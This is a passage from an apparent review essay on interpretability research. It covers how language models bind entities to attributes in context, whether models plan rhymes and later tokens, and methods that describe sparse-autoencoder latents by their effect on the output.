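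Four studies trace how models answer such questions. In their main experiments, no fact changes after the text states it, so they explain how a model finds the right item among several, but not how it updates its record when something moves.

### Matching tags

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-30b texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. They argue that the model marks "Alice" and "France" with one tag and "Bob" and "Thailand" with another, then answers by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's.

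One experiment replaced the model's state at the first country with its state at the first country of a different text. If that country was Italy, the model now placed Alice in Rome and left Bob in Bangkok. In the other text, Italy was paired with someone else, so the copied state can't have been linked to Alice by name. It must have contained something that matches whichever name comes first.

Feng and Steinhardt then tried to change the tags without changing the names or countries. They assumed that the state at a token is a sum:

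state at name e in pair k = f(e) + s(k)

state at country a in pair k = g(a) + t(k)

Here s(k) and t(k) are the tags. To estimate t(2) − t(1), they averaged the difference between the states at second and first countries over 500 samples, so that the particular countries largely cancelled out. Adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second exchanges the two tags. The table shows how often the model still answered as the original text requires, after a correction for its general preference for some answers:

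| Tags exchanged | Asked about the first name | Asked about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Names and countries | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The last row is the most informative, because the second exchange restored the correct answers by making names and countries match again. If the exchanges had simply damaged the model's state, two of them should have done more harm than one. The answers depend on whether two tags agree, so a tag's value can change freely as long as its partner's changes too.

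The tags also transfer between tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between the tags, which brought accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing. They then added differences measured on other texts. Differences from sentences about who likes which fruit restored accuracy to 80%, and differences from descriptions of coloured shapes restored it to 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own tags. Edited tags also affected a further step of reasoning, in which LLaMA-65b had to work out a person's favourite colour from the city where that person lives.

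But models don't always use tags. Feng and Steinhardt gave another model, Tulu-13b, multiple-choice options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before the question. They then replaced the states at the end of each option with the corresponding states from a text with the labels swapped. The model's choice of label almost always switched, even though the copied states covered only the last fragment of the word and the space after it, which were the same in both texts. Here the model seems to store the label itself next to the option, without a tag to link them.

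### The heads that answer box questions

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that do this matching in Llama-7B. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". The object comes before the box in the list but after it in the final sentence, so the model can't answer by continuing a repeated phrase, as an induction head would.

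They also ran the model on scrambled texts with other objects and labels. One connection at a time, they replaced what one head passes to another with its value from the scrambled run, and kept the connections whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right object. After removing heads that contributed less than 1%, they had a circuit of 72 of the model's 1,024 heads. It works in four steps:

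1. At the label's mention in the list ("F" in "Box F"), 5 heads collect information about the statement it belongs to.
2. At the same label in the question, 20 heads use this information to detect the position of the right object.
3. At the last token of the text, 7 heads bring the position forward.
4. Also at the last token, 40 heads use the position to attend to the object and copy it into the answer.

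Another exchange provides the evidence that steps 2 and 3 handle position. Prakash and colleagues recorded the outputs of these heads on a text that asked about, say, the first box in its list. They then inserted those outputs while the model processed a second text, which had different objects and labels and asked about the third box. If the heads carry position, the model should now name the first object in the second text's list. That object is the wrong answer to the second text's question and does not appear in the first text. By this test, 14 of the 20 heads in step 2 and 5 of the 7 in step 3 carry position. It remains unclear what the heads in step 1 pass on.

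"Position" here seems to mean a statement's place in the list, not a token's distance from the start. In follow-up tests, extra words at the beginning or between object and box made little difference, and the exchange produced the predicted object in 34% to 38% of cases. Adding another object-and-box statement at the beginning lowered this to 25%. These rates are all above the 14% expected from guessing among seven objects, but the exchange still failed in most cases.

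The circuit accounts for the model's accuracy. When Prakash and colleagues fixed all the other heads at their average outputs, the circuit's 72 heads alone answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the whole model. Random sets of 72 heads got almost none right.

Prakash and colleagues also asked why two versions of the model given extra arithmetic training did better, at 82%. The original 72 heads achieved 72% or 73% in these versions, so the circuit was still there. Inserting the outputs of the arithmetic models' step 4 heads into plain Llama-7B raised it to their level, which suggests that the extra training had improved an existing process. But a separate search in each arithmetic model found 175 heads. They describe these larger circuits as roughly containing the original one, although each includes only 54 of the 72 heads in the same roles.

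### Looking back twice

A year later, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) followed the process in more detail in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. If the question is what Bob believes Carla's cup holds, the right answer is "unknown" unless the story says that Bob can see Carla.

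They describe a pattern called a lookback, in which the model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier token beside content that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, is stored at the token where the model uses that content. The pointer serves as the query and the address as the key, so the model attends to the address and brings the content forward.

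The references in these stories are ordering IDs, which record whether a character, container or drink is the first or second of its kind. The model uses them in two lookbacks. At the token "beer", it stores the ID "first drink" with an address made up of the IDs of Bob and the bottle. In the first lookback, a question about Bob and the bottle supplies pointers that match this address, and the last token receives "first drink". In the second, the last token uses this ID to find the word "beer".

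The clearest test separates the ID from the word. Suppose the correct answer to the original story is "coffee", its second drink. Prakash and colleagues copied in the state of the last token from another story, which had different drinks and the correct answer "tea", its first drink. They tried this at each layer:

| Layer of the copied state | Model's answer | What the state must contain |
|---|---|---|
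| 34 to 52 | "beer" | A reference to the first drink |
| After 56 | "tea" | The word itself |

"Beer" is wrong in the original story and doesn't appear in the other one, so the copied state must have produced it by referring to whichever drink comes first. From layer 56 on, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

A third lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Prakash and colleagues tried to change an answer from "unknown" to the drink that Bob would have seen. Between layers 24 and 31, this worked only when they replaced the states at both the visibility sentence and the question. One would expect this if an address in one place had to match a pointer in the other. They couldn't determine exactly what this lookback retrieves.

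The evidence for belief tracking is weaker than the evidence for binding. When neither character can see the other, "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" has the same answer as "What did Bob put in the bottle?" And with only two characters and two drinks, an ordering ID only has to distinguish first from second.

### Position, word and pointer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested whether order still identifies the answer in lists of up to 20 statements. It compared three ways the state at the last token could identify the answer, using nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A positional signal refers to a statement's place in the list. A lexical signal refers to the word in the question, and the model retrieves whatever is paired with that word. A reflexive signal points directly to the answer's token.

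The reflexive signal is useful because information in these models passes only forwards. In "The pen is in box A", the state at "A" can include information about "pen", but the state at "pen" can't include information about "A". To answer which box the pen is in, the model can search for a box whose state includes information about the pen. To answer what box A contains, it has to find a pointer to the pen at "A" and follow it back. The running example is a question of this second kind.

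To separate the three signals, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired texts in which each signal leads to a different answer. One original text puts the bottle in box C, the pen in A, the ball in Q and the rock in N, and asks where the rock is. The other text puts the bottle in box Q, the ball in A, the pen in C and the rock in N, and asks where the pen is. They copied the last token's state from the second text into the first. The model's new answer reveals which signal it followed:

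| Signal in the copied state | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The third statement | Q |
| The word "pen" | A |
| A pointer to the token "C" | C |
| None that has an effect | N |

In Gemma 2 2B with 20 statements, the positional signal determined almost all of the model's answers when it pointed to the first or last statement, but only about 20% when it pointed to the middle of the list. In the middle, the lexical and reflexive signals had more influence, the lexical signal mostly when the answer came at the end of its statement and the reflexive signal mostly when it came at the beginning. When no signal predicted the model's answer exactly, the answer usually came from a statement near the one the positional signal pointed to.

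Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a reflexive pointer is just the answer itself. They copied a state that referred to "cod" into a text that doesn't mention cod, and the model did not answer "cod". When they copied the state one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, it answered "cod".

They combined the signals in a formula for the score of the answer in statement i:

Y(i) = w × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + u(l) × [i = l] + v(r) × [i = r]

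The positional, lexical and reflexive signals refer to statements p, l and r respectively. N is a bell curve centred on p whose width σ(p) changes along the list, and each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w, u and v and the width come from fitting the formula to the model's outputs under intervention. The next table gives the formula's similarity to the model's outputs on new combinations of p, l and r, where 1 is a perfect match. The texts describe who played which kind of music on which instrument.

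| Signals in the formula | Answer first in its statement | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| No signal, all answers equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the full formula, which scores 0.95 on average, and exact position, which they call the prevailing view and which scores 0.44. This comparison understates the importance of order of mention. Exact position puts all the probability on one statement, and the measure penalises confident mistakes so heavily that exact position scores lower than spreading the probability evenly. If position can also favour neighbouring statements, it scores 0.69 to 0.84 without the other signals.

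These numbers also come from texts in which the signals conflict. In ordinary text the signals agree, and the model consistently gave the shared answer when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal match the lexical or the reflexive one. Adding 10,000 tokens of filler between the statements weakened the lexical signal and made position almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first statement.

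### Could it all be counting?

These models might only be counting statements and matching the third box with the third object, rather than representing who has what. Nothing moves in these tasks, so that shortcut would always give the right answer.

The tags found by Feng and Steinhardt are compatible with this reading. They estimated the tags by averaging over first pairs and over second pairs, so the tags may encode only "first" and "second". Their strongest evidence against this reading comes from altering the position information that attention uses, so that the two names appeared to move past each other. The answers barely changed. When they did the same with the countries, the answers shifted slightly and gradually towards whichever country seemed to come later. The model therefore doesn't determine the binding from the tokens' positions when it answers. But it could have counted the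 statements earlier and stored the count in each token's state as an ordering ID.

The lexical and reflexive signals are harder to explain as counting, because each can lead to an item in a different place from the one the positional signal indicates. They rule out the simplest version of the shortcut, but they aren't evidence of anything as rich as a model of boxes and their contents. A lexical search only has to find an earlier copy of a word from the question and retrieve what accompanies it.

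Texts in which objects move would be a better test. If the apple moves from box A to box C, the first statement still pairs it with box A, so a positional, lexical or reflexive signal based on that statement would still lead to the apple when the question is about box A. To answer correctly, the model must also mark the statement as out of date or give more weight to later ones. Prakash and colleagues adapted their box texts from a dataset designed to test such changes, but used only texts without them.

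### Looking for a single unit

None of these four studies tests whether a single neuron or latent carries the binding. Feng and Steinhardt worked with directions, Gur-Arieh and colleagues worked with the whole state at a token, and the two studies led by Prakash used heads, whole states and subspaces (sets of several directions).

The closest examples of single units that track changing facts are the Othello neurons that respond to who owns a particular square. But an Othello board has the same 64 squares in every game, so a model can have units for each one. In a text, any object can be in any box, and no model has enough neurons for every pair. Tags avoid this problem because the model can reuse the same few for new objects in each text.

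This reuse would make a tag difficult to recognise from the texts where it is most active. A latent for the first tag would fire on "Alice" and "France" in one text and on "apple" and "A" in another. Like the neuron for repeated sequences, it would be easy to mistake for a polysemantic unit. If the tag means "first pair in the list", a short rule that counts statements would reproduce it. Otherwise, the tag describes nothing about the token that carries it and is useful only because another token has the same tag, so no description of the token where the latent fires would be enough.

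A tag may also not correspond to a single latent. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt found that mixtures of tags worked as new tags, as long as the two pairs' tags were far enough apart. When the tags were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. The tags therefore seem to form a continuous range, which a sparse autoencoder could divide among several latents in many ways. Crowding of tags within this range might also explain why positions blur in the middle of long lists, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the states of different statements overlap.

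In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire very often, which researchers have suspected are artefacts of training. They sorted these dense latents into classes, one of which they call "context binding". They also removed the directions that dense latents represent from the model's state and trained new autoencoders on what remained. Fewer new dense latents formed, so the density seems to come from the language model and not from the autoencoder. A latent for a tag could plausibly be dense, since most texts mention several things that a model has to keep apart.

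But the name of the class doesn't show that its latents do the same job as Feng and Steinhardt's tags. Their exchange experiment could settle that for any candidate. If a latent carries the tag, exchanging its values between the two names should make the model give each person the other's city, and also exchanging them between the two countries should restore the original answers. A latent that merely disturbs the model might pass the first half of this test, but we would have no reason to expect a second disturbance to undo the first.

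## Words planned before they are written

The tags that match names with cities refer to words already in the text. A unit can also represent a word the model hasn't written yet, so a rule that matches that word has no text to match.

### A rabbit at the line break

The best-known example is from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

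A model could write this line one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end, which is roughly what Lindsey and colleagues expected. To check, they trained a sparse network with 30 million units to stand in for the model's neurons, much like the transcoders in the Othello study, and traced which units had contributed to "rabbit". Many of the important units were active at the line break, before the second line began. Units at "it" had activated units for rhymes with that sound, which had then activated units for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" units strengthened others that make "rabbit" likely to come next.

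Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" units, the second line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, suppressing the rhyme unit instead gave a line ending in "jaguar", which suits the hunger but doesn't rhyme. In another test, they suppressed both candidates and activated a unit for "green" at each token in turn. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

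The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" units promoted units for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". This explains why the comparison disappeared along with the word "rabbit".

The researchers also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the published successes ends with "a timid hare", so the researchers may have counted near-synonyms as successes.

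The 70% measures how often the model follows a plan that someone else has inserted. The couplet shows that a model can also plan a rhyme itself, but how often it does so is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found units for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. For the rest, they can't tell whether the model didn't plan or their network lacked the right units. They also say that their tracing method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of prompts, and that the published cases are successes.

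### High recall that misses the planning

The "green" unit also fires on the word "green" in all sorts of text, even when it is misspelled, so it isn't reserved for planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report that the planning units they found in other models likewise represent a particular word whether or not the model is planning to write it.

Suppose that a "rabbit" unit of this kind fires 100 times in a large sample of text, 95 times on the written word and 5 times at line breaks where "rabbit" is a candidate rhyme. The sample has 10,000 line breaks in total, and 20 of them follow a line that ends with "habit", "grab it" or a similar phrase, including 4 of the 5 where the unit fires. Three possible rules would score as follows:

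| The rule predicts a firing on | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall at line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rabbit" | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| "rabbit" and every line break | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| "rabbit" and line breaks after a listed rhyme | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

A researcher who chose the rule with the highest F1 would get the only one that misses all the planning. The overall recall of 0.95 barely reflects performance at the line breaks because they make up so few of the firings. The researcher would notice the problem only by calculating recall separately for the firings where the word itself is absent.

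N2G would probably miss these firings. When the unit fires at a line break, the word "rabbit" often appears a few tokens later, and if the written word activates the unit more strongly, N2G will build its path from that word. A random sample of 16 firings, like the one Gao and colleagues used, is better but still has a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of including no firings at a line break.

The interventions show that the five firings are not noise, though they might look like it because nothing about a line break suggests a rabbit. The unit's activation at the line break changes a whole line of the poem, while ablating the unit on the word "rabbit" comes too late to change that word.

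A token rule can capture some of this if it has a list of rhymes, as the third rule shows. The list has to contain sounds rather than spellings, because "grab it" and "rabbit" might not share a token. The rule would also be wrong whenever the model prefers a different rhyme, since that choice depends on what the first line is about.

### Preparation or coincidence

A unit can help with a later word even if the model didn't learn it for that purpose. In the couplet, the first line mentions a carrot, so a unit related to rabbits might help the model predict "hunger" and incidentally help with the rhyme. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this incidental help "breadcrumbs". They use "pre-caching" for cases where the model computes something because it may help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one.

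Pre-caching can arise because of how training works. A model's loss on a text is the sum of its losses at each token, ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ. Later tokens can read the state at token i through attention, so the computation at token i affects ℓᵢ and all the losses after it. The training signal for that computation is

∇ᵢℓᵢ + Σ ∇ᵢℓⱼ (summed over all j > i)

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the parameters as the model uses them at token i. The first term rewards predicting the next token, and the sum rewards being useful later. Wu and colleagues trained models without the sum, which they call myopic training. Later tokens can still use anything they find in earlier states, but training no longer encourages earlier states to prepare for them. The myopia gap, meaning the myopic model's loss minus the ordinary model's, therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

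They first tried this on an artificial task that makes preparation worthwhile. The model reads a series of random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. At most positions it only has to repeat the current number, but at some it has to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer model can hardly compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when a position requires the sum. The ordinary models did this even when only 1% of positions required the sum, a rate at which about 90% of the sines (0.99¹⁰) are never needed. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary model's error was 0.096, and the myopic model's was 1.10.

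In ordinary language, the difference was much smaller. These are the losses of models with the architecture of GPT-2 small on 64-token passages:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Current token only, no access to earlier ones | 5.33 |

The myopic model achieved 94% of the improvement that comes from reading earlier tokens. The remaining gap of 0.12 means its typical probability for the correct token was about 11% lower. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model of this size relies mostly on breadcrumbs.

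*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Gemma 2. The study used a linear map trained to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the model's current state. Features learned through pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features directly useful for the next token.

Both results are averages over ordinary text, in which few tokens are line breaks in a rhyming poem. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared general text with rhyming couplets. In general text, a linear classifier predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a baseline using only token frequencies. At the line break of a couplet, where the rhyming word was also about eight tokens away on average, it did far better. The task seems to matter in artificial settings too. *Internal Planning in Language Models*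 (2025) found that, before producing any output, models trained on an artificial grammar mainly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded tokens much further ahead.

Lindsey's interventions show that Haiku uses its "rabbit" units to reach the rhyme, while myopic training tests why a model would learn to compute them. A unit that also influences the next few words has some immediate use, so in principle it could develop without any reward for helping later.

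### What counts as a plan

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) used classifiers to predict properties of a model's answer from its internal state before it began to write, and treated success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that this test is too easy to pass. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a classifier could predict many later tokens, but the model doesn't need a plan to continue the series.

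They require a representation of the future word to cause the model both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit (backward planning). Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin." A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and ablating that representation may prevent it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" with or without that representation, so this is only forward planning. Haiku's couplet meets both conditions because the comparison prepares for the word "rabbit".

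Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned similar requirements into a procedure for testing autoencoder latents. A latent counts as a plan for a later word if it meets two conditions. The word must be among those the latent most promotes, and subtracting the latent's direction must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the word from the output. If the latent affects the word only at the position just before it, the model counts as improvising. The procedure excludes words that already appear in the prompt and interventions that reduce the output to nonsense.

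### Couplets in open models

Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the carrot line, and it improvised "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of its latents met the criteria for planning at any word before "habit". Latents that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when latents for the rhyme's sound combined with latents for compulsion, which "had to grab" had activated. A good rhyme that fits the first line therefore doesn't show that the model planned it.

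Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a very different conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 1,050 first lines in ten rhyme families with the help of another Claude model. For each pair of families, they computed the average difference between a model's states at the end of the first lines, and added 1.5 times this difference at a single token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme also changed. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

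Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in a line lead up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All 23 models chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, even though the line it had to rhyme with was gone. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and begins at 1 billion parameters.

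The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A first line that ends in "fright" is likely to lead to a second line about darkness, which could easily end in "night" without planning. Steering mostly avoids this problem because averaging over many lines removes their individual subjects. But it worked most consistently at the last word of the first line, where changing the model's state is a little like changing the word itself. A model that selects a rhyme only at the end of the second line would also use the new sound, so success at this position doesn't show that the model chose a rhyme in advance.

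Hanna and Ameisen looked more directly for backward planning, in which a planned word shapes the words before it, in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used 985 first lines and steered the rhyme units at the end of each line towards a different sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, so forward planning was present. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original second line and the steered one, then had the model finish both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have found it more easily there, but it did about equally well with both lines.

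The larger Qwen models seem to do most of their rhyming near the end of a couplet's second line, where units that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound. A few couplets also involve units for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such units in simple stories, the models sometimes adapted a whole phrase to fit the word, but they seldom planned an entire line.

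Ma and Rui tested where a model holds the information that determines its rhyme. In Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, they replaced one token's state with the corresponding state from a couplet with a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line took the new rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the state at the last word of the first line worked well in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Around the same layer, replacing the state at the line break began to work, and in layer 33 it produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. This figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%.

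In every other model, replacing the state at the line break had almost no effect in any layer, while the last word remained important in all of them. A classifier could also read the rhyme from the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but these models apparently did not use that information, just as many neurons separated German from English without affecting the output.

Even Gemma's result is more modest than Haiku's. Five attention heads carry most of the information about the rhyme to the line break, and the strongest of them attend almost entirely to the last word of the first line. These heads move a sound from one token to the next, which is different from choosing "rabbit" and writing towards it, as Haiku did. Ma and Rui measured which rhyme the second line ended with but did not test whether its earlier words led up to that rhyme.

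### Plans a few tokens long

Open models show clearer signs of backward planning when the planned word is close. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found units for "accountant" that were already active at "is". A rule that matches the written word would miss this activity, just as it misses the activity for "rabbit" at the line break.

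Ablating such units made the models produce "an" less often where it was correct. Multiplying the activations by five where a model had wrongly chosen "a" often made it switch to "an". Neither intervention had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the more common article and a model can choose it by default.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" unit raises the probability of "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. When they repeated the interventions with all other units held fixed, the effects became much weaker, so the planned word must act largely through other units that choose the article. The models also planned for "1" when choosing "is" over "are" after "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". This wouldn't be explained by a model treating "an accountant" as a single long word, since "is 1" is not a fixed phrase.

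Nainani and colleagues looked for plans in the way the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B solved 60 basic Python problems. They classified 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not clearly classify the other 36. One planned solution sorts a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers 1. A latent promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed this latent, the model closed the bracket instead and left the instruction out.

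At least one of the 13 is doubtful. The model solves a problem about tetrahedral numbers with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the procedure identifies a latent at the word "find" in the prompt as the start of a plan for the "2". But "find" appears to come right after the standard opening that asks the model to write a function. The model would not yet have read what it has to find, so it was probably not planning the formula. The latent may promote numbers in general, and suppressing it may disrupt the solution for some other reason. The procedure could also miss real plans because it excludes words that appear in the prompt.

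### Does planning grow with scale?

Several results point to more planning in larger models. In Pythia, Wu and colleagues found that the myopia gap increased with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that the two smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had similar planning units but often activated too few of them. In Gemma 3, a classifier at the line break outperformed one at the first word of the second line by 0.11 with 1 billion parameters and by 0.38 with 27 billion.

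Size alone doesn't predict which models plan. Llama 3.1 70B did not use the rhyme at the line break, while a Gemma model less than half its size did. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* also found that its classifiers did better on larger models within a family, but not across families. Researchers disagree about the smallest model that plans, mostly because Hanna and Ameisen's test for backward planning is harder to pass than the tests Maar and colleagues used.

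Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan backwards, that is, to choose a word to fit one planned for later. If a model predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an" for the next prediction, so the model never has to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own output, might create more pressure to plan, but they did not test this.

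The comparison by Nainani and colleagues comes closest to a test, though it compares Gemma 2 2B with and without instruction tuning. The untuned version solved all 11 problems on which the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version had planned. The untuned version still planned on many of those 13, sometimes towards the wrong token. On the tetrahedral problem, it had latents for both "2" and a minus sign, and wrote an incorrect formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign latents, it wrote the correct formula.

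## Units defined by their effect on the output

The effect of a planning unit is easy to miss because it may appear several words after the unit fires. A unit's immediate effect can be just as hard to guess from the text it fires on. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that fires mainly in text about competition in business and finance. Amplifying this unit makes the model write about war. The unit apparently helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

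A list of business words might perfectly predict when this unit fires, but the list wouldn't show that the unit promotes "war". Someone who knew only that the unit promotes "war" might assume it was about battles and armies.

### Reading a unit's effect

A model computes the scores of all possible next tokens, or logits, by multiplying its final state by a matrix called the unembedding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' first method, VocabProj, applies this step to the unit's own direction v:

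w = W_U × LayerNorm(v)

W_U is the unembedding, and LayerNorm rescales the model's state just before the unembedding. The highest numbers in w belong to the tokens that the unit promotes most, as long as later layers don't alter its contribution. GPT-4o mini writes a description of the unit from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

The second method, TokenChange, does take later layers into account. It runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens, forces the unit to a high value, and calculates for each token in the vocabulary

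change = average of (logit with the unit amplified − normal logit)

over all positions in the passages. GPT-4o mini then describes the unit from the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking. Both methods take less than a hundredth of the computing power of the usual approach, which searches a large body of text for the passages where each unit fires most strongly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call that approach MaxAct.

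### A test for each side

They then tested how well each kind of description predicts what activates a unit and what the unit does. For the input test, another language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the unit's highest activation in each sentence is greater, on average, for the first five than for the other five.

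The output test forces the unit to four different values while the model continues three short openings, such as "I think", then repeats this with two other units chosen at random. A judge model reads the unit's description and tries to pick the set of texts that the unit produced from the three sets, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

The evaluation covered 9,600 latents, 40 per layer from each of several autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from an instruction-tuned Llama model. For Gemma latents that describe the state between layers, MaxAct descriptions passed the output test 49.2% of the time, VocabProj descriptions 56.5% and TokenChange descriptions 54.9%, each with a margin of error of 2.2 points. On the input test, descriptions written from both output-side lists scored 53.1%, only 3.5 points below MaxAct. Descriptions that combined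 input-side and output-side information beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

The results for other latents are less clear. These are the percentages of descriptions that passed:

| Latents | Test | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, output of neuron layers | Input | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 |
| | Output | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 51.6 |
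| GPT-2 small, state between layers | Input | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 |
| | Output | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| GPT-2 small, output of neuron layers | Input | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 50.2 |
| | Output | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.1 |

(The margins of error are mostly between 2 and 3 points. Scores on the input test can fall far below 50% because a latent that stays silent in all ten sentences counts as a failure.)

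Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that output-side descriptions better capture what a unit does. That is true of the Gemma latents, but the table shows little or no advantage for the GPT-2 latents between layers, and VocabProj scores slightly below MaxAct for Llama. Output-side descriptions have a much larger disadvantage in describing what activates a latent, because the tokens it promotes are often a poor guide to its inputs.

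Adding output information to the activating passages improves results on the input test substantially, possibly because a unit's inputs and outputs often concern the same subject. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest a less interesting reason, that a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the unit.

They also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma latents by hand. In 41% of cases, the two descriptions were similar. In 23%, VocabProj gave a broader version of the same concept, and in another 23%, the descriptions complemented each other, as with business and war. One such latent fires on political events and promotes words for days, weeks and months. In the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. These percentages apply only to descriptions that passed both tests, so they may not hold for latents in general.

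### Latents that seemed dead

Some latents never fire on the text that researchers use to describe them. In some Gemma autoencoders, these "dead" latents make up as much as 29% of the dictionary. MaxAct can't describe them because there are no firings to examine, but VocabProj and TokenChange don't need any.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-side descriptions of 1,850 dead latents to look for text that would activate them. For each latent, they tried 150 sentences written by a language model and 1,450 short strings of tokens from the two output-side lists. They activated 62% of the latents for the state between layers, but 9.1% of those for the output of neuron layers. One latent promoted tokens related to games and players, and it fired on a line about player agency and branching narratives.

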